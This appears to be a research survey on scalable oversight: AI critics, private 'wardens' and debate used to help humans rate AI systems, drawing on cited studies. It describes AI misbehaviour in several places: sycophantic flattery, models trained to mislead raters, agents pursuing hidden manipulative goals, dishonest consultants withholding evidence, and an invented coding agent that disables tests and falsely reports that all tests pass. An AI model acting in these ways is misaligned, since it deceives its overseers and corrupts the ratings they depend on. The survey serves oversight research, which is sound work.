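# Using AI agents to help humans rate other AI systems reliably

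## Why human ratings of AI systems can be inconclusive

People rate an AI system by judging what it has produced or done. They approve or reject an answer, say which of two answers they prefer, or score a piece of work on a scale. As AI systems take on work that most people cannot check, researchers have tried using other AI agents to help the rater. These agents criticise the work, argue about it in front of the rater, or investigate the system and report what they find. Such methods are part of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Their usefulness depends on how unreliable ratings are without them.

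Developers rely on ratings when they train a model, evaluate it and decide whether to release it. OpenAI used ratings in all three ways for one update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks to the training signals, then tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' feedback and launched the update in late April 2025. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. The thumbs data was only one of several changes in the update, but OpenAI thinks it probably made the problem worse. The users' ratings may well have been sincere, but they were a poor guide to whether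 the model was behaving well.

Ratings can also determine how dangerous a company considers its own model. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development because it could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The evaluation group METR reported in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic could no longer learn much from most of the autonomy tests, since the model already scored near the top of them, and that the conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff members.

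### Long, specialised and agreeable work

The most obvious obstacle is that careful rating takes time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared finished work, some by AI models and some by people, on tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. A single comparison took over an hour. Training a model requires far more ratings than anyone can collect at that pace. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) notes that in practice, developers usually collect ratings from individuals working under time pressure. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on ratings.) Hurried raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve answers just because they are assertive or long.

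More time does not help raters who lack the knowledge to judge a response. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that crowd workers can label simple images well but cannot reliably judge whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound or whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Using AI models as raters does not solve this problem, because two models may agree that a response is balanced when an expert would disagree with both.

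Ratings can also reflect how much people enjoy an answer rather than whether it is right. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one model with instructions to put accuracy above agreement, to flatter the user mildly, or to flatter the user strongly, and with no special instructions. On a test where a simulated user keeps pushing a different answer, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the unmodified model 59.6% and the strong flatterer 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy or revised an email with one version each, and those who used the accuracy-first version rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other groups rated theirs. These people never saw the test, so they were not rejecting its correct answers, but a developer who chose among the four versions on satisfaction alone would have passed over the most reliable one. People did not rate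 the flattering versions significantly better than the unmodified model, perhaps because it already agreed with users a good deal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a flattering model with one that was not, and participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more.

### What makes a rating conclusive

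A rating is conclusive when it has four properties. First, it is accurate, meaning it matches the verdict a competent expert would reach with enough time, or a known right answer where one exists. Second, it is calibrated, so a rater who claims to be 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. Third, other competent raters agree with it when they look at the same work. Fourth, it is robust, so it stays accurate after developers have optimised the system to score well on it.

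Agreement is the easiest of these to measure, and it is often poor. The professionals Patwardhan and colleagues recruited agreed with one another 71% of the time. Some of their disagreement was a matter of taste, since they weighed style and layout as well as correctness. Taste does not explain the disagreement in *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a study of 2,611 interviews conducted by a deployed AI agent. Two reviewers of the same batches differed in severity by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the 0.53 by which the agent improved between March and August 2026 after correction for differences between reviewers. A change of reviewers had flattened the trend in the raw scores. In a small medical study, *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), the two experts differed by 0.67 points on average, while the systems they were comparing differed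 by only 0.39.

High agreement between raters can also be inconclusive. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual points that human and AI reviewers made about papers in the Nature family of journals. The scientists agreed 60% of the time on whether a point was significant and 86% of the time on whether it was correct. But for correctness, Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.28. Two raters who call nearly everything correct will agree often, even if they cannot tell good points from bad. Another statistic, which is less affected by lopsided verdicts, was 0.82 for the same ratings, so a claim that raters agreed means little unless the reader knows how agreement was measured.

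Robustness is harder to establish, because a rating can look sound until someone trains a model on it. Wen and colleagues trained a model on a reward that imitated human judgements. The model barely improved on a reading test, but people given three minutes per answer approved its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often than before the training.

### How much a flag tells us

Suppose one in five of a system's outputs is faulty, and a rater working alone flags 80% of the faulty outputs and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 outputs, the rater flags 16 of the 20 faulty ones and 24 of the 80 sound ones. Only 16 of those 40 flags are correct, so a flag raises the probability of a fault from 20% to 40%. A flagged output is still more likely to be sound than faulty, even though the rater catches most of the faults.

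With AI help, the same rater might flag 90% of the 20 faulty outputs and 10% of the 80 sound ones. That gives 18 correct flags and 8 false alarms, so about 69% of the flagged outputs are faulty.

Nearly all of that gain comes from the drop in false alarms. A flag would have been correct 43% of the time if the help had only raised the share of faults caught from 80% to 90%, and 67% of the time if it had only cut the false alarm rate from 30% to 10%. An AI helper that points out more possible flaws may therefore leave the rating no more conclusive if the rater also starts to flag more sound work. Flags are also less reliable when faults are rare. If only 2% of outputs are faulty, a flag from the assisted rater is correct about 16% of the time.

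Adding a second unaided rater can also make ratings more reliable. If the two raters make mistakes independently and both flag an output, the probability that it is faulty is 64%, almost as high as with AI help. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the probability stays at 40%. The same arithmetic applies to AI helpers, whose errors may well be correlated.

### The system, the helpers and the judge

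Every scheme for assisted rating involves a system under study, one or more helper agents, and a judge. The helpers examine the system's answer, work or conduct and tell the judge something about it, and the judge gives the rating. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one. Researchers like model judges because they are cheap and quick, but results with them are only indirect evidence about human judges.

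Developers can use copies of the system under study, rival models, or weaker models as helpers. Copies are as able as the system and can follow what it did, but they are likely to share its blind spots and might collude with it against the judge. Rival models of equal or greater ability may notice faults that a copy would miss, but the judge can't check their claims any more easily than the system's own. Developers have less reason to fear deliberate deception from weaker models they already trust, but these models will miss faults that are beyond their ability to detect.

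Any helper must have some advantage over the judge to be useful. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who first proposed debate between AI systems, asks in what way the helpers know more. In many experiments, the advantage is information asymmetry, meaning that the helpers can read a text that the judge cannot. Success in these experiments may not carry over to a capability gap, where everyone sees the same material but the helpers reason better.

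The judge also cannot assume that a helper is acting in good faith. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) compares the judge's position to that in a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. He wants the judge to be free not to decide, and to stay at 50–50 if the case is incomplete, even when one side has argued much better than the other. The judge then reaches fewer verdicts, so that the ones reached can be trusted.

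### Measuring whether the help works

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) records that Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, where the supervisor lacked time. By 2022 it also covered the oversight of systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs, so the supervisor may lack ability as well. The same paper found no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

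If nobody can check an AI system's work, nobody can tell whether AI help made human ratings of it better. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned this into an experimental design. Non-experts work with the model, without any help from experts, until they believe they have got it to perform reliably. Experts score the result only at the end, and the researchers then revise the method and start again. They want a method that would work the first time with no experts to correct it.

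Their own trial was a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. People scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant on MMLU, and 48.6% and 76.8% on QuALITY. The assistant alone scored about 66% and 67% at best, so the people were adding something. The study was small, with four participants counted on each task after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each. It also showed participants the right answer after every question, which real oversight would not. More recently, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied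 the same design to non-experts directing an AI system as it builds software.

Sandwiching requires people who can still outperform the system, and they become harder to find as systems improve. Researchers can instead put the judge at a disadvantage, by limiting their time or hiding a text from them, as long as the researchers know the right answers from another source.

Human judges' accuracy with AI help means little without a baseline. The obvious baseline is direct judgement, in which the judge decides with no AI help. A stricter one is consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the consultant argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half, and the judge could question it. Human judges who saw only the question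 and two possible answers were right 60% of the time, while those with a consultant were right 78% of the time, averaged over both halves. A scheme with two opposing agents has to beat 78%, not just 60%, before anyone can credit the improvement to the opposition.

To compare results across tasks, researchers often report the performance gap recovered. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where weak models supplied the training labels for stronger ones, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses it for the same purpose. For assisted rating it becomes:

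performance gap recovered = (accuracy with help − baseline accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − baseline accuracy)

The fraction of the gap recovered measures how far help moves a judge's accuracy from a baseline, usually direct judgement, towards expert accuracy. It is 0 if the help made no difference, 1 if the judge did as well as an expert, and negative if the help misled the judge. Based on published estimates of expert accuracy (90.0% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY), participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues recovered about 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY.

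The percentage of the gap recovered depends on the expert accuracy used as the ceiling. In the study by Khan and colleagues, consultancy raised human judges' accuracy by 18 points. That gain recovers 62% of the gap if experts score 89%, a figure taken from earlier work, but 45% if they score 100%. The researchers regard 89% as a lower bound because they had kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

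The measure also doesn't capture calibration. On the MMLU questions, the assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%. They got more answers right, but their calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy, doubled from 6 to 12 points. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the four participants' votes, 81% of the answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were correct.

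## A single AI critic that shows the rater possible flaws

The simplest form of assisted rating uses one AI critic. After the system under study answers a task, the critic reads the task and the answer and lists possible flaws, usually quoting a passage and explaining what is wrong with it. The rater checks each point, ignores any that are wrong, and rates the answer.

An AI critic can help a rater because checking a named flaw is often easier than finding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) uses a logic puzzle as one example. The system must set nine variables to true or false so that every clause in a long formula holds. A rater has to go through the whole formula to approve an answer, but if the critic names a clause that fails, the rater only has to look up the three variables in it.

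A confirmed flaw shows that an answer is wrong, but the answer may still be wrong if the critic finds nothing. Some flaws are hard to check even after the critic has named them. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, which raises economic questions that may depend on climate predictions. Other flaws are spread across several parts of an answer. In *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, McAleese and Trębacz acknowledge that their work on OpenAI's critic covered only errors that it could point to in one place.

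AI critics also often invent flaws when asked to criticise a sound answer, and a rater who can't tell these from real flaws will mark the answer down. As in the earlier example of flagged outputs, these false alarms can cancel the benefit of finding real flaws.

### Early tests with human raters

Saunders and colleagues paid people to list every flaw they could find in short summaries. Some also saw up to eight critiques from a language model, and they found about 50% more flaws than those working alone. To test whether people were finding real flaws, the researchers had writers plant a hard-to-detect flaw in a summary. People with the critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the flaws reported with critiques to be valid, and 73% of those reported without them. But because people with critiques reported more flaws overall, they also reported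 more invalid ones, roughly 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2.

The critiques also lowered people's ratings of the model's own summaries, to an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without them. The researchers had no independent measure of quality, so they could not tell whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. The paper compared it with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs that other contractors had deliberately inserted than the human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to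 human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented problems much more often than the contractors did. Contractors who started from its critique and could delete comments invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors working without it. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers could adjust this balance, but did not know which setting would produce the best ratings. They describe the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints as "still quite high". McAleese and Trębacz add that raters sometimes made mistakes after seeing invented problems.

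In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they said the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. This comparison exaggerates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged. Contractors may also have lowered some ratings because of problems the critic invented.

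In the most direct test of accuracy, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation, since they had sampled many solutions to find correct ones but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

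On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a newer critic, a code reviewer that can search a whole repository and run programs. These abilities help it catch more bugs and raise fewer false alarms. OpenAI uses it on every proposed change to its own code and prioritizes precision over catching every bug.

### When a critique helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated why critics help in some cases and not in others. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker AI judge. The stronger model wrote an answer, and a second copy of it, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers call this debate, but the critic was closer to a reviewer than to an opponent because it was free to agree with the answer.

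The tasks had answers that a computer could check. They were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce exactly the right new grid. The judges saw the whole task and answer, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

Each judge rated answers in four conditions: the answer alone, the answer with the stronger model's defence of it (consultancy), the answer with the critic's first statement, and a full debate in which both sides made further speeches.

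The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge who approves nearly everything can still score well on accuracy. F1 combines precision and recall for one kind of verdict. For the verdict "incorrect", precision is the share of the judge's "incorrect" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge labels incorrect.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

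Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect", can rise much more than accuracy does. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who approves all 100 is 75% accurate, but has an F1 of 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so the macro-F1 is 0.43. A judge who catches 15 of the 25 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 5 correct ones is 85% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.78.

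| Task | Stronger model and judge | Tasks each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Gain from one critique over the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points | +18.5 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points | +17.7 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points | +14.0 points |
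| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points | −1.6 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points | +2.3 points |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. The estimates for the logic puzzles are imprecise, and the true gain from debate for the Opus pairing could plausibly be between 6 and 26 points.

Part of the gain for the larger Qwen pairing came from the judge's instructions, which told it to be sceptical and to build its own test cases. This made it worse at rating answers without a critic. With simpler instructions, its gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. When Elasky and colleagues kept the original instructions but used the 122B model as the judge, the gain fell to 3.3 points. In both cases, the judge's score without a critic rose, while its score with one barely changed.

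The judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong answers. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge rejected about 40% of the wrong answers under consultancy and about two thirds in debate, while rejecting about 5% of the correct answers in both. Its overall error rate fell from 19.5% to 12.1%. By contrast, when Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, 21% of all its verdicts were rejections of correct answers. Seeing the critic's first statement cut this to about 1%, so a critic can also help by agreeing that an answer is correct.

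Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it saw the full debate or only the critic's first statement. For the larger Qwen pairing, the single critique used about half as much text per problem as the full debate. These results are for ratings of finished answers, and rebuttals may still be useful in training.

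### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic must meet two conditions to help. First, it must classify answers as correct or incorrect better than the judge does from the answer alone. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, or less than one point better. The critic was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone is not enough.

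In the other three, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. The judges did not clearly outperform their critics, so a developer could have got similar results by using the critic's verdicts directly. A separate judge is more useful when the critic might be dishonest, but the researchers never told a critic to argue against its own view.

The second condition is that the judge checks the critique's claims instead of just summarising or believing them. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus review how the judges reached their correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, the judges did some of their own checking for 78–100% of these verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so for 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. No human has checked Claude's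 labels, but the gpt-oss judge's drop is too large to be explained by a few labelling mistakes.

In one example of useful checking, the task was to write a program that builds a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program accepted some totals that were too small because it compared them with *n* instead of 2*n* − 1, the smallest possible total. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again and tried three nodes with a total of 3. The minimum for three nodes is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

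The gpt-oss judge failed to make a similar check. The critic had correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of test cases, falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved it with 99% confidence.

Critics in this study missed flaws more often than they invented them. Across the pairings, 7–20% of their verdicts endorsed a wrong answer, while 0.8–1.7% rejected a correct answer on the logic puzzles and 3.0–10.7% did so on code. The researchers think false rejections were more common on code because a false description of how a program runs can sound plausible to a judge that doesn't run it, whereas a false rule in a puzzle quickly fails on the example grids. In one case, a critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program, then repeated the same faulty trace after the other model pointed out the omission.

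These conditions explain the results of only five pairings, and neither held in the two that did not benefit. The study therefore cannot show what happens when only one condition holds. It also does not show whether human judges are less likely to check an answer when they have a critic.

### Checking a critic before using it

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers' shorter account of the study, recommends a three-step audit before deployment.

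1. Collect a small sample of the kind of work the judge will rate, with known right verdicts.
2. Have the judge rate the sample alone and the critic label each answer correct or incorrect. If the critic's macro-F1 is not clearly higher, the critique is unlikely to help.
3. Show the judge the critiques, and examine how often it tests their claims and how often it merely restates them.

The third step is harder with human judges, who may not write down their reasoning. A developer could mix in some critiques with invented flaws and count how many of these critiques people accept. The developer would also need to repeat the audit whenever the judge, the critic or the instructions change, since a stronger judge removed most of the gain for the larger Qwen pairing. The first step is hardest for work that nobody can reliably check, so developers may have to run the audit on easier tasks and hope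 the result carries over.

### A private adviser during a conversation

A critic can also warn people while they are still talking to an AI system. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) tested this in a preregistered study with 120 people. Each participant talked to AI agents about four decisions: whom to hire, which files to let a coding agent access, which business plan to present, and where to invest. The agent had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired, in two of the conversations and helped honestly in the other two.

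Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation. After each of the agent's messages, the warden either sent the participant a short private warning with a suggested action or sent nothing. The warden had no access to the agent's private reasoning and could not block its messages. The agent was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Manipulative agents got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for investments, 39 for file access and 38 for business plans. The 19-point reduction for hiring was not statistically significant. The warden was weaker than the agent, but it only had to spot manipulation better than the participant did to be useful. The study measured people's decisions, not their ratings of the agent, so it is indirect evidence about assisted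 rating.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the agent was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring conversations, the warden often flagged an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the participant. Some false alarms did little harm. For example, when a coding agent made a justified request to read a folder, people usually offered to share specific files instead of refusing.

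Half the conversations in the study involved a manipulative agent, probably far more than most people encounter. If losing a good decision matters as much as avoiding a bad one, a warden with these average effects does more harm than good when fewer than about one in five agents are manipulative.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models took the place of the participants. Wardens cut the success rate of manipulative agents from 34.7% to 12.3%, but they also cut the success rate of honest agents by 14.8 percentage points. Even with the weakest wardens, manipulative agents succeeded only 13.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% with wardens as capable as the agent. Warnings that explained the problem reduced manipulative agents' success rate by 23 percentage points more than fixed alerts did. The researchers did not test fixed alerts on people, so the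 human participants may have been reacting to what the warnings said, to getting a warning at all, or to the warden's presence. The simulations can't show which, because the models followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did.

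## Two AI agents that argue opposite sides before a judge

A critic that invents a flaw can mislead a rater because nobody answers it. In a debate, another agent can. Two AI agents argue for different answers, each tries to win, and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. The simplest version has five steps:

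1. Both agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the answers and the statements and decides which agent wins.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The judge's instructions can be as simple as "pick the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, a developer can stop after step 2 and use the answer, since the training debates have shaped it. A developer can also run a debate about a finished piece of work and use the verdict as a rating.

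The rewards sum to a constant so that one agent can gain only if the other loses. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), if the judge sides with the first agent with probability *p*, that agent's expected reward is *p* and the other's is 1 − *p*. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seemed honest, but decided against it because nobody has a definition of honesty to check against, and the agents could settle on lies that are consistent with each other.

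Small changes to the rewards can undermine this opposition. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge debates between other people and between copies of GPT-4. They scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 50–50, both score −1. If the judge ends at 90–10, the winner scores −0.15 and the loser −3.32. Debaters who are equally likely to win or lose would then average −1.74, so both would do better by leaving the judge undecided. If the score were the probability itself, they would average 0.5 either way.

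### Why honesty should win

The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater defending a false answer has to respond to every challenge with a reply that fits the facts the judge can check, while the opponent only has to find one reply that doesn't.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. The honest debater points to a small area and says it is the cat's green eye. The other debater, who claims the picture shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. If it were grass, there should be more green just above or below it, so the liar has to invent something else. Eventually the dispute narrows to the colour of one pixel, which the honest debater can reveal. They built a website where people could play this game, and report that the honest player usually won, but they only played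 it informally.

If lying loses debates, an agent trained to win should learn to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues hope that both agents will do this at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither agent can do better by changing only its own.

The judge can decide without hearing every argument. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents haven't compared the beaches or the summer temperatures. If each agent always gives its best reply, a single line of argument shows which answer would hold up against all the other lines of argument. In theory, this lets a judge settle questions far too large to check directly.

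### What the argument assumes

The judge has to decide the final point correctly. The judge may get it wrong if one agent's false claim matches what the judge already believes, because the other agent's reply may depend on a premise that the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or limiting debate to questions that people judge well. The judge also has to reward an agent for admitting that a question is too hard, but only if the agent can defend that admission, because otherwise agents could win by saying that every question is too hard.

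In the original proposal, a debater wins by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent's other points sound convincing. Michael and colleagues did not give their judges this rule, because debaters on the honest side also make mistakes. At least one of those debaters lied on purpose, thinking it would help. The judges still tended to rule against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) treats the choice of rule as a mathematical problem in which the facts limit the arguments available to each side.

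The debaters also have to be about equally capable, since a much stronger agent could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Two copies of one model are equally capable, but they may both miss the same errors.

Finally, the agents have to learn honest strategies during training and keep using them. Irving and colleagues describe one way this could fail. Two agents learn to be honest, and with no lies to catch, they lose the ability to catch them. One agent then starts lying again and wins for a while. Most experiments do not test this because they prompt existing models to debate without training them on the judge's verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) is an exception.

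An obvious objection is that training an AI system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues share this concern, but they answer that an opponent with the opposite incentive can point out the deception. Their answer is only as strong as the assumptions above.

### The 2018 image experiment

Dialogue systems in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each digit. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They chose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. A search program, rather than trained models, played the debaters. It tried out 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge.

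| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins when the liar can change its answer | Honest wins when the liar commits to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The middle column is the closer comparison with the judge's accuracy on random pixels because the judge chose among ten digits in both cases. Debate improved accuracy there by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six. The last column is not directly comparable because the liar had committed to an answer, which made the judge's task easier by leaving only two digits to choose between. But the researchers also tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked, which made the task harder.

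Order of play also mattered. With four pixels and a liar that could change its answer, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when it moved second, which let it reveal the last pixel, and 51.0% when it moved first.

The experiment showed that an honest debater can beat a lying one when the evidence is genuine and both debaters search well. It could not show whether people can follow a debate in words.

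### A debate about a coding agent's report

A judge can also use debate to rate what a system has done. In this invented example, a company asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in its billing software. The agent reports that it has fixed the error and that all tests pass. A manager who can't read code has to decide whether the report is true. Two other AI agents can see the test log and the record of the coding agent's changes. One argues that the report is true, and the other argues that it is false.

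The agent defending the report quotes the end of the log:

`Process finished with exit code 0`

It explains that this code means no test failed. The challenger accepts that, but says that three tests never ran, and quotes another line:

`SKIPPED [3] tests/test_invoice.py:88: temporarily disabled`

These are the tests that check rounding. The defender replies that they were already switched off when the coding agent started work. The challenger then quotes the record of changes, where a plus sign marks a line that the coding agent added:

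`+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="temporarily disabled")`

The coding agent itself had switched off the tests. The manager concludes with 95% confidence that the report is false, so the challenger's reward is 0.95 and the defender's is 0.05.

If someone really had switched the tests off months earlier, as the defender claimed, the case would have been harder to judge. The two agents would have agreed on every fact, and the manager would have had to decide whether "all tests pass" covers tests that never ran. A debate can establish what happened, but the manager also needs a clearly worded question to judge.

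In a consultancy, where there is no challenger, an agent defending the report could quote the exit code and leave out the skipped tests. If the manager asked whether any test had failed, the agent could truthfully say no. The manager would have to think to ask whether every test had run, and then doubt the claim that the three tests were already off. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are in much the same position whenever they decide whether to accept a single model's answer.

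Michael and colleagues saw this problem when people acted as consultants. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the human judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The consultants discussed tactics such as saying that the text contained no evidence for the other answer.

### Design choices

Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their answers, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides, because they need an agent to argue for the wrong answer to test whether it loses. Assigning answers might make consultancy, in which a single agent advises the judge, look worse than it would be in practice. An assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, while a capable system choosing its own answer would be wrong less often.

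*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared assigned sides with "open debate", in which one agent argues for the answer it chose itself and the other has to oppose it. The judges were AI models. When the first agent chose a wrong answer, the judges noticed much more often in open debate than when a consultant made the same choice. When it chose the right answer, they did somewhat worse than with a consultant, because the opponent persuaded some of them to reject it. On the reading tasks, where the agent chose correctly 88% of the time, the judges were more accurate overall with a consultant. Forcing an agent to disagree is therefore most useful when the system under study is often wrong. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree, so it did not have to argue against right answers.

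**Quotations.** In a debate about a text that the judge cannot read, a dishonest debater could invent a passage. Many experiments therefore check quotations automatically. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a program that searches the text for each quotation and marks it as verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. The program marks a quotation as unverified even if the debater only miscopied a word.

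Khan and colleagues tested what quoting adds, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurate when they could quote but not argue. The researchers kept both arguments and quotations because people find that format more natural. A verified quotation can still mislead, as the exit code in the billing example shows. It is also only as reliable as its source, so a coding agent that can edit the log can give both debaters false evidence.

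**Length.** Longer arguments won more often with a GPT-4-Turbo judge, so Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per turn. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations, so a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. Without a limit, the debaters could eventually show the judge the whole text, and the experiment would no longer test whether debate can make up for the judge not having read it. Irving and colleagues favor short statements for a different reason. They argue that a very capable system would find it harder to manipulate a person in a single sentence.

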